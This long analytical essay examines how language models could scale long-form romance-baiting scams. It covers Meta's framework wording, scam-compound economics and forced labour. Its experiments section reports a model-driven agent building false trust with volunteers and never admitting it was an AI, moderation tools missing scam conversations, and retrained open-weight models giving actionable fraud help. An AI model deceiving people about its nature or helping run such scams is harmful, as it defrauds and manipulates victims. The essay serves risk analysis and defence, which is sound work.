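# Large-scale automated scams as a catastrophic-risk scenario for language models

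## Long-form scams and the safety framework that lists them

In a long-form scam, the scammer builds trust over many messages, often for weeks or months, before asking for money. In romance baiting, a common variety, the scammer feigns friendship or romance and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Language models can write these conversations cheaply and in many languages. Meta counts such fraud, on a large enough scale, among the catastrophic outcomes that can hold back the release of its most advanced models. The other outcomes on its list involve cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI.

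A woman in Arizona met a man on the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel. They exchanged messages for some time, and once she trusted him, he suggested that she invest in cryptocurrency. She bought some through the exchange Crypto.com and transferred all of it to a platform he recommended. The platform was fraudulent, and she lost $63,000, according to the US Department of Justice. Investigators identified her as the second victim of a scam in which a supposed friend also took nearly half a million dollars from a man in Ohio.

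### What sets a long-form scam apart

Most romance-baiting cases follow a similar sequence. According to the Department of Justice in a forfeiture case over $848,247 in cryptocurrency, the first contact typically comes through a text message that looks misdirected, a dating app, or a professional or investment group. The scammer wins the victim's affection or trust, boasts of their own or an associate's success with cryptocurrency, and then often steers the victim to a fake platform. When victims try to withdraw their money, scammers often tell them to pay extra fees or taxes first. The Department of Justice (2026) noted that victims who pay still get nothing back when it announced the return of $470,735 to victims of one such scheme. Romance baiting is also called pig butchering, which likens the victim to a pig fattened before slaughter.

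Some long-form scams involve no investment, or use it as one pretext among several. Nwadialo, a Nigerian man sentenced to five years in the United States, told one victim that he was investing money for her, but he also asked for help with his father's funeral and his son's school fees. Prosecutors quoted by the Department of Justice said that he and his accomplices had worked this way for over 15 years. One victim spent three years in a "relationship" with his invented persona and learned the truth only from the FBI.

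A long-form scammer has to build a relationship with the victim, who must make the payments willingly and usually more than once. Other frauds don't require this. In mass phishing, criminals send much the same message to huge numbers of people, hoping that a few will click a link or give up a password. In one-off impersonation, a caller poses as the victim's bank, employer or grandchild and presses for a payment before the victim has time to check. In payment-card fraud, the thief may never speak to the victim, since a card number is enough.

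The sums involved reflect that difference. Jingliang Su went to prison for laundering the proceeds of a scheme run from scam centres in Cambodia. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Role in Crypto Scam Targeting Americans* reports that the scheme took more than $36.9 million from 174 American victims, or about $212,000 each, though an average like this can hide a few enormous losses among many smaller ones. No phisher expects that much from one person. A phisher can accept a tiny conversion rate, the share of people contacted or engaged who end up paying, because another million messages cost very little. In a long-form scam, somebody has to keep every conversation going. That work is a bottleneck, a step that limits how many victims the operation can handle or how much money it can keep. The limit may already be rising. Kinetz (2026), in *Four days to make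 victims fall in love*, reported on a man whom traffickers had taken to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he used software built on American AI models to chat with more than 100 people in a typical shift.

### From the Seoul commitments to Meta's rules

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules about which dangerous capabilities it tests for in its models and what it does when it finds them. A few developers had such rules by 2023. Such frameworks became the norm after May 2024, when leading AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep it below its threshold.

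Meta signed the Seoul commitments and cited them in the opening sentence of its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), published on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit. Version 2 was published on 7 April 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and its statement of scope no longer refers to Seoul. The framework applies to a new or substantially modified general-purpose model if it is likely to be more capable than existing models in one of the listed risk areas, or if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 computing operations. It can also apply to a model that matches an earlier one Meta had already judged dangerous without safeguards.

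Meta starts by using four criteria to select catastrophic outcomes, which it defines as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harms that could plausibly result directly from access to advanced AI. For each outcome, its staff and outside experts develop one or more threat scenarios, which describe how someone could use a model to cause it. From each scenario they derive the enabling capabilities, the things a model must be able to do for the scenario to work. Evaluators test the model for these capabilities and judge how much it would add to the scenario. Meta uses the results to assign a risk threshold of "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical", which determines whether it may release the model as it stands, must add safeguards first, or needs safeguards even to continue developing it.

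The fraud outcome is labeled Cyber 3 because it is the third cybersecurity outcome. Its threat scenario, TS.3.1, is a large automated scam operation. One of the enabling capabilities is managing large numbers of online accounts with little human help. A model that could do this would count as "high" risk only if evaluators also found that it contributes enough to the scam operation as a whole.

Meta gives two reasons for basing its rules on outcomes. The outcomes worth preventing change more slowly than models' abilities do. Meta also argued in 2025 that focusing on outcomes keeps it from reading too much risk into a single capability. This seems fair, since an agent that can plan a long task and work through a series of websites is as useful to a travel agency as to a scammer. But the approach depends heavily on how Meta words each outcome and scenario, because evaluators measure a model's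 contribution against that wording. Meta publishes only examples of the enabling capabilities and leaves out the full steps of each scenario, saying it is still weighing transparency against security.

A model's contribution is measured as uplift, which is how much better, cheaper or faster someone does with the model than in a world without it, called the baseline. In 2025 a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Significant uplift short of that put it at the high level. In 2026 Meta made "substantially contribute" the main test, which its glossary explains as being a material factor. The older critical test was nearly impossible to meet for scams, because a fraudster who loses access to one capable model can generally find another.

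Meta's assumptions about adversaries also depend on how it releases a model. It has long published open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For these, it assumes adversaries can change the model's behaviour by training it further, but for a model that stays on Meta's servers, it considers only what outsiders can do through the interface.

### The two wordings of Cyber 3

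Meta rewrote both the outcome and the scenario between February 2025 and April 2026. Hardly a phrase survived intact.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Widespread economic damage" | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" |
| Who suffers it | Individuals or corporations | Individuals or organisations |
| Means | Scaled long-form fraud and scams | The same, plus extortion |
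| Examples of scams | Pig butchering | Pig butchering, phishing, baiting, impersonation |
| Extent of automation | The scam flow from end to end | One or more steps, in a scam flow that is "significantly scaled" |
| Steps named | Grooming, infrastructure evasion, coordination across platforms, movement of funds | Those four, plus targeting of victims, messaging, and generation of content and personalities |
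| Point of comparison | Significantly below the price of black-market services | Significantly less cost or time than is feasible without frontier AI |
| Example capabilities | Operating websites and software tools; long-term planning in many steps | Running chains of financial accounts; creating and managing tens of thousands of accounts |

The change in how much a model must automate widens the scenario most. Under the older wording, a model had to automate a whole scam, from grooming the victim with friendly messages to moving the money out of reach. A model that convincingly groomed thousands of victims but left people to move the money would have fallen outside the scenario. In 2026 Meta joined the steps with "and/or", so automating one step can be enough, provided the whole operation grows significantly and becomes much cheaper or faster. The growth condition is new to the scenario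 but narrows it little in practice, because the outcome was already worded as "scaled" fraud in 2025.

Some steps are much harder than others. A US court sentenced Daren Li, who had worked with scam centres in Cambodia, to 20 years in his absence. The Department of Justice said that he and his co-conspirators laundered over $73 million from American victims. About $59.8 million of this went into accounts linked to US shell companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Court Hands Crypto Scammer 20 Years in $73m Case*. Li had his associates open bank accounts for the companies, and together they monitored the transfers and the conversion into cryptocurrency. A chatbot that wrote perfect love letters would not have done any of this work for them. Such a chatbot would not have met the scenario under the 2025 text, but it might under the 2026 text.

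By contrast, Meta made its examples of enabling capabilities much more specific. The 2025 examples were general skills that almost any good software agent has. The 2026 examples are moving and laundering funds through many accounts, and running tens of thousands of realistic profiles, both with minimal human involvement. In these examples, Meta refers to the "manual bottlenecks" that hold scam centres back today, and to conversion rates far above those of current operations. If the examples were treated as requirements, they would undo much of the widening, since few models could launder money competently. But they are only examples, and an evaluator could add an easier capability, such as keeping up a long conversation, without departing from the text.

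The new point of comparison is harder to interpret than the old one, a black-market price. Investigators can look up that price, because criminals sell one another scam websites, stolen identities and laundering services. But the price falls as the sellers adopt AI, so each new model would have had to undercut a lower price than the last. In 2026 Meta compares instead with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", and it adds time to cost, so a scam that is faster but no cheaper can now qualify. Meta's glossary defines Frontier AI as a model that Meta itself is developing. Taken literally, the baseline is a world in which criminals lack Meta's new model but still have everyone else's, and the new model may add very little to those. If the phrase means advanced AI in general, the baseline is a world of scams run by hand, and almost any capable model would look like a large improvement.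 The framework supports both readings. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have only existing resources, including existing AI models. But one of its criteria for catastrophic outcomes sets the comparison in a world without general-purpose AI.

The changes to the description of harm broaden it in two ways and probably narrow it in a third. "Widespread" damage suggests many victims, whereas a "significant" loss could fall on a few people or a single firm. The $36.9 million loss in the Su case was surely significant for the 174 victims, but it would hardly count as widespread economic damage in a country the size of the United States. Replacing "corporations" with "organisations" adds charities, schools and public bodies. But economic damage can include the cost of policing or of lost trust in online dealings, which "financial loss" probably leaves out.

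The mention of casualties is the oddest addition, because Meta describes no way for a scam to cause deaths or injuries on a large scale. The scenario under the outcome covers only running scams and moving money. In the 2026 version, all three cybersecurity outcomes contain the same phrase about large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and all three scenarios make the same comparison with a world without frontier AI. It looks as though Meta wrote this wording for hacking and then reused it for fraud.

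Adding extortion, phishing and impersonation widens the range of crimes and makes it less clear what counts as a long-form scam. Phishing rarely takes more than a message or two, but it is now an example under an outcome that still refers to "long form fraud". Perhaps Meta means "long form" to describe only the fraud, not the scams or the extortion. Either way, a model that helped only with quick deceptions fits the current text reasonably well, though it would have been a poor fit for the 2025 version.

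Meta does not give a sum of money in either version. The only quantity in the text for Cyber 3 is the tens of thousands of accounts. Meta also leaves "widespread" and "significant" undefined. An economic-damage threshold, the loss above which a rule or law counts a harm as catastrophic, would settle how much damage qualifies. Meta does set a figure for hacking, where a model that solves at least 75 per cent of the simple test challenges in any category, given ten tries at each, has to go on to harder tests.

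Meta also does not explain why it rewrote Cyber 3. In the 2026 version, Meta promises to justify its changes in a change log at the end. The April 2026 entry covers the new name, the new threshold language, the addition of loss of control, and changes to governance, reporting and the definition of Frontier AI, but not the rewording of the cybersecurity outcomes. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement published a day later, contains nothing about fraud or scams either.

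The April 2026 wording appears to be current. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, cites version 2 as the framework used for that model's release. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026), published in October, describes an assessment of Meta's next models that uses the same three risk areas and risk-level names. Meta has committed to updating the framework at least every twelve months, so a third version is due by April 2027.

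## How a long-form scam makes money and what automation changes

Meta assumes in its scenario that automating some of the steps would let a scam operation grow a great deal while spending much less. That follows only if the automated steps are the expensive ones or the ones that limit its growth. Most of the staff spend their time on conversation. But an operation also needs accounts that platforms don't close, victims with money to lose, and somewhere to send the proceeds, and automating conversation provides none of these.

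### The work, stage by stage

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside romance-baiting operations between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level workers, predominantly trafficking survivors, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent made first contact with targets or built their trust. The other 13 per cent ran the business, took the victims' money, laundered it and maintained the technology. These figures come from a single division and may not hold across the trade, though insiders from other compounds described the same handover of targets from junior to senior staff.

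The work begins with finding people to write to. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) analyses 26 manuals for scam workers. The manuals describe operations that buy databases of potential victims from identity brokers or search for victims on social media and dating apps. The workers also need profiles to write from, which they often register with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. The supply of usable accounts limits this stage, because platforms close the ones they detect.

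A first message costs almost nothing to send. A junior worker sends a text that looks misdirected, or a friendly comment on a post, and waits for replies. The expense comes afterwards, so the worker starts screening targets at once. One Malaysian survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn a target's age, job, city, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then dropped people who had little money, rarely answered or stayed doubtful.

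Building trust takes most of the labour. For weeks or months, workers use scripts to keep up a persona, and sometimes bring in a stand-in or face-swapping software for a video call. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) measured part of this work using Chatterbox, a system in which a language model plays invented victims whom scammers contacted on two social networks. In seven weeks, it talked with 568 scammer accounts. Conversations that got past the opening exchanges averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. Payment details typically appeared only after 70 messages or more, and most conversations never included them.

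A long-form scam is limited by the worker's time, so scammers try not to waste it. Many asked the invented victims whether they were real, and in a fifth of conversations they requested a selfie. Some Nigerian scammers used a codeword to find out whether they were talking to another scammer. Asyalı and colleagues note that scammers also test targets by asking for something small, such as a gift, to see whether they comply.

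Once the victim trusts the persona, senior staff take over and bring the victim onto a fake investment platform. The platform is cheap. A worker held in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, had heard that a copy sold for a little over $200. Skilled persuaders are harder to find, and insiders said that operators give this stage only to their best people because a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. Other scammers invent an emergency instead and need no platform. One who wrote to Chatterbox claimed to have a daughter in trouble, and Nwadialo claimed to have a father to bury.

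Victims lose large sums through repeated payments. On a fake platform, the victim first makes a small deposit and may withdraw a "profit" in real money. Griffin and Mei, in *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, traced such inducement payments on public blockchains, the ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers. One draft counts over 32,000 a year and another over 98,000, so the number is uncertain, but on either count operators routinely pay victims to make the platform look real. The victim then makes larger deposits, and the operators charge invented fees when the victim tries to withdraw. The payments stop when the victim runs out of savings and credit or breaks off contact.

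Launderers then have to put the money out of reach. It typically passes through mule accounts, which are bank accounts that other people open or lend, sometimes without knowing why. It then goes into cryptocurrency, through a series of wallets to private brokers, and back into ordinary banks. Griffin and Mei estimate that transaction fees for the cryptocurrency transfers are only about 0.33 per cent, or $165 on a $50,000 loss. Those fees don't include what the operator pays mules and brokers, or what police seize. Griffin and Mei also found that criminal enterprises moved about $27.8 billion a year into suspicious exchange accounts between 2021 and 2023. Time reported in 2024 that 84 per cent of the volume they traced was in Tether, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar.

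### Forced labour as a business cost

Much of the cheap labor used to talk to victims comes from people who cannot leave. OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report from the UN human rights office, cites credible estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. In 2023 the same office had cited at least 120,000 in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*. The 2023 and 2026 figures cover different areas, so the difference between them is weak evidence of growth.

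Recruiters deceive most of these workers about the job, the conditions or both. Managers often confiscate their passports. Survivors told OHCHR of working 16 to 19 hours a day and of torture in front of colleagues to warn teams that performed badly. A man from Bangladesh had to sign an 18-month contract to make $200,000 in profit for the company. A Thai survivor had a target of $9,500 a day and faced fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound for missing it. Some workers paid $3,000 or more to get out, and families reported ransom demands of up to $100,000. Amnesty International interviewed 73 people released from Cambodian compounds and concluded that all of them were trafficking victims, according to NPR's *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (2026).

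Operators pay wages, though fines and invented debts reduce them. WIRED obtained the internal group chat of a compound in the Golden Triangle, the border region of Laos, Myanmar and Thailand. Base pay there was about $500 a month for 75 hours a week, or roughly $1.50 an hour. Operators also have to pay for recruiters, food, dormitories and guards, and they often pay local officials for protection.

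All this makes the workforce cheap to use but hard to expand or hide. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a 197-acre compound, and police and soldiers can find a place that large. In February 2025, raids along the border between Thailand and Myanmar freed about 7,000 people in just over two weeks. After raids, operators often resume work or move elsewhere and soon replace the people they lost, but they have to recruit, move and train each replacement. An operator who ran the conversations on software could do without most of the dormitories and guards, so police would have much less to raid.

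### The break-even rate

A conversation pays when

p × L > k

where p is the conversion rate, L is the average loss per victim and k is the cost of one conversation, whether or not the person ever pays. Dividing by L gives the break-even conversion rate, k/L. As an illustration, suppose L is $50,000. If a conversation costs $200, at least 0.4 per cent of conversations must end in payment, or one in 250. If the cost falls to $5, the break-even rate is 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000.

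By the same formula, if a conversation costs $200, one in ten people with only $2,000 to lose would have to pay for the operator to break even. At $5 a conversation, one in 400 is enough. Cheaper conversations could therefore lead operators to pursue many poorer people whom they now drop, and the average loss would fall as the number of victims rose.

An average loss of $50,000 is cautious compared with published figures. Asyalı and colleagues cite an average of $155,117, and ProPublica reported in 2022 that 1,838 victims known to an anti-scam group had lost about $169,000 each. But people with very large losses are probably the most likely to seek out such a group, which would raise its average. In the compound that WIRED studied, more than 30 workers each defrauded at least one person within 11 weeks, for about $2.2 million in total, or less than $75,000 a victim. Strictly, L should count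 only what the operator keeps after returning small "profits" to victims and paying the launderers.

The $200 figure is more doubtful, at least for forced labour. Scammers wrote about two-thirds of the messages in the Chatterbox conversations, or about 30 per conversation on average. If each message took two minutes, an average conversation took an hour of a worker's time, which would cost about $1.50 at the base pay WIRED found. Even if housing, guards and managers multiplied that by five, the total would be under $8. A romance scam lasting several months would cost more, but $200 buys around 130 hours of work at that wage.

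Software costs even less. The model behind Chatterbox cost $72.61 for a month, or roughly 20 cents per conversation if the month was typical. Most of the expense came from reading, because the model needs the earlier messages to compose each reply. At its busiest, it took in about 90 tokens, or fragments of text, for every one it wrote. A discount on repeated text reduced the bill. A scammer's full costs would be higher, because Chatterbox played the victim, who wrote half as much as the scammer, and because people supervised it. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) put the model cost at about 2.5 cents per payment in a simulated delivery-fee scam that usually took only three or four turns, with models playing both seller and buyer.

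Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour still cost less than paying for access to a model. That is hard to believe now given these later bills, unless the insiders were also counting engineers and failed trials. If the estimates are roughly right, though, forced labour had already made conversation cheap compared with what a victim loses. Automation may help operators more by increasing capacity than by cutting costs. An operator who wants ten times as many conversations can pay a bigger model bill instead of trafficking and guarding thousands more people.

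### Herley's filter

Scammers have not always been able to converse with targets cheaply, and that expense helps explain why their opening emails are clumsy. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why so many emails promising a share of a fortune mention a country that readers already associate with fraud, when the scammers could surely invent a different location. In one online catalogue, 51 per cent of such emails named Nigeria and another 34 per cent named another West African country.

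Herley argues that the implausible story saves labour. Sending an email takes almost no work, but corresponding with everyone who answers takes a lot, and many of those people would grow suspicious and back out before paying. An absurd opening puts them off at the start, and those who still reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would attract more eventual victims, but it would also draw so many replies from people who never pay that profit would fall.

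The model behind this is simple. Let d be the share of people who would pay if approached, G the net gain from each of them and C the cost of an approach. Approaching everybody is profitable when d × G exceeds (1 − d) × C, or, rearranged, when

d > C / (G + C)

G is what remains of the victim's payment after subtracting the cost C, so G + C is the whole payment. The condition is therefore the same as p > k/L, with p equal to d because the scammer approaches people without choosing among them.

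Usually d is far too low for that, so the scammer has to choose. Herley supposes that scammers rank people by how promising they look and work down the list. Near the top, payers are relatively common. Further down, each additional payer comes with more and more people who take up time and send nothing. The scammer should stop when the ratio of the extra share of payers reached to the extra share of non-payers falls to

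((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

When payers are rare, this ratio is high, so the scammer has to stop near the top of the list and misses most of the people who would have paid. In some of Herley's calculations, a tenfold fall in the density of payers cuts the number of victims found a thousandfold.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. The familiar story may just be what beginners copy, while more skilled scammers earn more with something else. This is a fair objection to his explanation of the Nigerian emails, but the more general claim, that scammers avoid spending effort on people who won't pay, has much better support because workers in the compounds described doing that.

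Romance baiting can open with a text that seems meant for someone else. Because this is plausible, it screens out fewer people than an implausible opening would, and a worker has to sort likely victims from the rest early in the conversation. A language model can do that sorting for cents, so the scammer can afford to use a believable opening, keep talking to doubtful people and wait longer before giving up on anyone.

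Herley's model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would pay, that each payer loses $50,000, and that the scammer uses the weakest of the three rankings Herley plots. With this ranking, a randomly chosen payer scores above a randomly chosen non-payer 90 per cent of the time. For a population of one million, an illustrative calculation gives:

| | Conversation costs $200 | Conversation costs $5 |
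|---|---|---|
| Break-even conversion rate | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Conversations worth starting | About 1,600 | About 182,000 |
| Victims, out of 100 who would pay | 13 | 82 |
| Actual conversion rate | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Total loss | About $650,000 | About $4.1 million |

When the cost of a conversation falls fortyfold, losses rise only about sixfold, because the scammer was already talking to the best prospects and only 100 people in this population would ever pay. That is still a very large increase, but it takes more than a hundred times as many conversations, and the calculation assumes that the operator can find accounts for all of them and process every payment.

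### What stays scarce when talk is cheap

Talk is only part of what an approach costs. Suppose that each conversation also uses $20 worth of accounts, phone numbers and bought data. Automating the talk then lowers the total from $220 to $25 and the break-even rate from 0.44 to 0.05 per cent, about a ninefold improvement. The $20 is hypothetical, but whatever the true figure is, cheaper models cannot bring the total below it unless they also help with the accounts.

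Staffing sets a similar limit. If software replaced all of the 87 per cent who make contact and build trust, the Myanmar division could handle the same number of victims with about an eighth of its people. But handling eight times as many victims would still require eight times as many senior persuaders, managers and launderers. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep control of the final stage even as the rest becomes automated. That forecast may become outdated, because it reflects the risks syndicates were willing to take in 2025. In a small experiment in the same study, participants trusted a model more than they trusted human partners.

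Accounts are probably the first thing to run short. An operator with a hundred times as many conversations needs many more profiles, and a platform can close them in batches when they behave alike. The scammer accounts that Chatterbox talked to had a median age of 60 days and a median of 18 followers, which is consistent with scammers replacing them often. But an account need not last long, because in 63 per cent of the conversations the scammer asked to move to another channel, usually a private messaging app, where the original platform could no longer see what happened.

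Collecting payment is harder to scale with text alone. Herley noted in 2012 that criminals could steal bank passwords by the million but still had to recruit and manage mules to empty the accounts. Cryptocurrency has removed some of that work, and the figure of $27.8 billion a year suggests that the middle of the laundering chain has ample capacity. The tighter constraints are at the ends, where a victim's bank can stop a transfer and a launderer has to turn cryptocurrency back into spendable money. Holding the proceeds is also risky. In October 2025, US authorities announced the seizure of $14 billion in bitcoin in their case against the Cambodian businessman Chen Zhi. Charlemagne Labs has analysed such bottlenecks for Meta, whose own two examples of enabling capabilities concern accounts.

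If one of these limits is already holding an operation back, cheaper conversation may not increase victims' losses. An operator who can launder only $1 million a month will use a model to employ fewer people and keep the savings, while victims lose the same amount. The extra profit might later pay for more mules or better launderers, but that takes time.

Victims and their money are also limited, and scammers compete for both. In seven weeks, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted Chatterbox's 37 invented victims, or about 128 for each. The researchers had designed these personas to attract scammers, and one gang may run many accounts, so ordinary users presumably receive far fewer approaches. Still, the result suggests that many scammers already contact lonely people who post in public. If every gang adopts the same models, much of the additional conversation will be with people whom another gang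 would have robbed anyway, or who have become wary after many seemingly misdirected messages.

But a model that persuades better raises p, which adds victims even if k stays the same. Fluent translation also lets scammers reach people whose languages few of them could use before. These people have received fewer such messages and may be less suspicious. A gang with spare laundering capacity and access to a new language could increase its takings very quickly. Automation could therefore barely change the losses from one operation and multiply those from another many times over, depending on which resource runs out first.

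Cheap automated conversation also changes what defenders can do. Herley suggested flooding scammers with plausible people who would never pay, since every wasted conversation took up their labour. That works less well when a model handles the conversation and each wasted one costs only a few cents. But defenders can now run decoys just as cheaply, and use them to collect information. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes an automated system that exchanged 18,797 messages with real scammers in 2,638 engagements over five months. It tried to get scammers to reveal the accounts where they wanted the money, so that banks could shut them down. Scammers cannot replace a closed account simply by holding more conversations. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models what happens when both sides use agents, including the possibility that scammers adapt until the decoys learn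 little of use.

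## What experiments show about language models as scammers

Low-cost automated conversation is of little use to a scam operation if victims don't fall for it. Researchers can't ethically steal people's savings to test this, so they replace the theft with a harmless request, such as to install an app or donate a small bonus. Some studies also use a stand-in for the victim. How much we can infer about real losses from a result depends mostly on what the researchers replaced.

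### A week of conversation with a model

The experiment by Gressel and colleagues came closest to a real long-form scam. They drew on their interviews with insiders and victims to imitate the trust-building stage. They recruited volunteers through a university and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer would chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers did not reveal that one partner was a language model. The results cover only the 22 volunteers who finished, out of 32 who enrolled.

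The human and AI partners both followed a seven-day agenda based on scam playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversations platonic. The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. The AI partner was an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages and OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise each day's chat, so that it could refer to earlier days. It texted in a casual style and could restart the conversation after a long silence.

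On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. When the model asked, 46 per cent did so, compared with 18 per cent when the human asked. Volunteers also rated their trust in both partners on questionnaires. The model scored higher overall, by a gap that would be unlikely if people trusted both equally (p = 0.007). It led clearly on emotional trust and felt connection. It also scored higher on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, but that difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.076).

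The trust scores are better evidence than the app installs. Of the 22 volunteers, about ten (46 per cent) installed the app the model recommended and four (18 per cent) installed the one the human recommended. Since every volunteer received both requests, the strength of the result depends on how many installed both apps. McNemar's exact test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, gives p = 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. With any smaller overlap p is at least 0.07, and with none it is 0.18. The human also recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, so some volunteers may have wanted one app more than the other.

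The human partners also had only two days of training. A worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and a quota to meet, often under threat of violence, and Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably have done better. This weakens the case made in WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), which presented the experiment as a sign that AI may handle most of the con better than people do. Part of the model's lead might remain against real scammers, though. Volunteers typically sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener, which is hard to be when handling dozens of chats, as scammers do.

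Some volunteers suspected during the week that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. When the researchers later revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Alternatively, the signs may have been noticeable during the conversations, and people who expect a machine would notice them sooner. In that case, the model's success could shrink as the public gets used to such scams. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

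### From an app to a life's savings

A long-form scam works only if the victim gets through several steps, so its conversion rate is roughly a product:

p = (share who keep talking) × (share of those who follow a small instruction) × (share of those who then send money)

The experiment measured how many people who keep talking to a new friend will install an app for them. Its rules largely determined how many kept talking, because volunteers had agreed to chat every day, whereas real targets often stop replying. The share of installers who would then send their savings to a platform the friend recommends is unknown. If it were one in 50 for both the model and the human, the model would succeed with about 0.9 per cent of the people who keep talking and the human with about 0.4 per cent. But the share may be lower for the model, because the extra people who installed an app for it may not have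 cared much either way and could be the first to refuse when a request becomes expensive.

The 46 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many people would send money to a real scammer, and Gressel and colleagues don't present it as one. The volunteers were asked to install an app, which is free and takes seconds to undo. They also knew that researchers were running the study, which gave them good reason to think the request was safe. Sending savings to an unfamiliar platform usually takes several transfers, and a bank or a relative may object before the last one.

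The request is still more relevant than it looks, because the fake investment platform in a romance-baiting scam may be an app. Senior staff ask for the money, so a model that only gained victims' trust and handed them over would do a junior worker's whole job. It might have to keep up its persona for months, though, and a seven-day test can't show whether it could.

Both models are now old. Anthropic responded that the study had used an older Claude model and that newer versions undergo more testing intended to reduce deceptive behaviour, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Outperforms Humans at Building Trust for Online Scams*. Newer models are also far better at long tasks, so they are probably more skilled at this kind of deception, though they may be less willing to engage in it. The gain in skill seems likely to matter more than any drop in willingness, because scammers can pick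 whichever model suits them, including open-weight ones that no developer can recall.

### Why the safety filters missed it

Gressel and colleagues also tested three tools that developers use to screen conversations: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They couldn't ethically send real victims' chats to these companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations. Experts on such scams checked 40 per cent of them. None of the tools correctly flagged any of the conversations. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8 per cent, but always for the wrong reason. In one case it classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

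The conversations covered only the first contact and the trust-building, so they contained little for a filter to flag. Llama Guard did well when the fraud was visible in the text. It flagged 97.6 per cent of conversations in which the scammer posed as a tax official and 75.6 per cent of those involving a fake overpayment for goods. The other two tools flagged none of these, because they mainly check for abuse. A filter strict enough to detect romance baiting one message at a time would also flag ordinary conversations between people becoming friends.

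Gressel and colleagues suggest following a conversation over days and looking for patterns such as quick intimacy followed by talk of money. That should work better, but the company running the model may never see the second half of the pattern if a human takes over before the request for money. The test did not cover other clues a company might have, such as one customer conducting hundreds of similar courtships.

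Asking a model directly whether it was an AI did not help either. The researchers gave three models the scammer's persona, asked each one 100 times, and never got an admission.

### Helping the criminal or talking to the victim

A much larger study by the UK government's AI Security Institute reached a more reassuring conclusion. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested how much 14 models would help someone commit a romance scam, impersonate a chief executive or steal an identity. They wrote requests for three kinds of offender: a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. Each test was a series of 12 fixed prompts covering six stages of a fraud, from planning to reaching more victims. Only some series stated a criminal purpose. The team ran 20,088 evaluations.

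Experts from law enforcement helped to write the scoring rules, and GPT-4.1 applied them. One scale measured actionability, meaning how ready an answer was for use in a fraud. A refusal scored 1, generic information scored 2, material that a criminal could use immediately scored 4, and working tools scored 5 or 6. Of all answers, 88.5 per cent scored 1 or 2, and 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more. On a second scale, 67.5 per cent of answers were rated no better than what a web search would find. The team relied on experts' judgement for this comparison and ran no searches.

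Two of the models were open-weight models that outside developers had retrained to remove their safeguards, and 22.5 per cent of their answers scored 4 or more on actionability. One of these, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average score, though it is far smaller than the commercial models it beat. Larger and newer models did not generally score higher. The scores seem to have depended more on whether a model would answer than on its knowledge.

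According to *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, the useful answers came "almost entirely" from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures support a weaker claim. The team ran the 14 models in about 30 configurations, mostly to vary how long they reasoned, and only two of these configurations used models with weakened or removed safeguards. If every configuration answered the same prompts, those two produced only about a quarter of the answers that scored 4 or more. The rest came from models with whatever safeguards their developers had given them. Mistral Medium, one of these models, had the highest average on the second scale.

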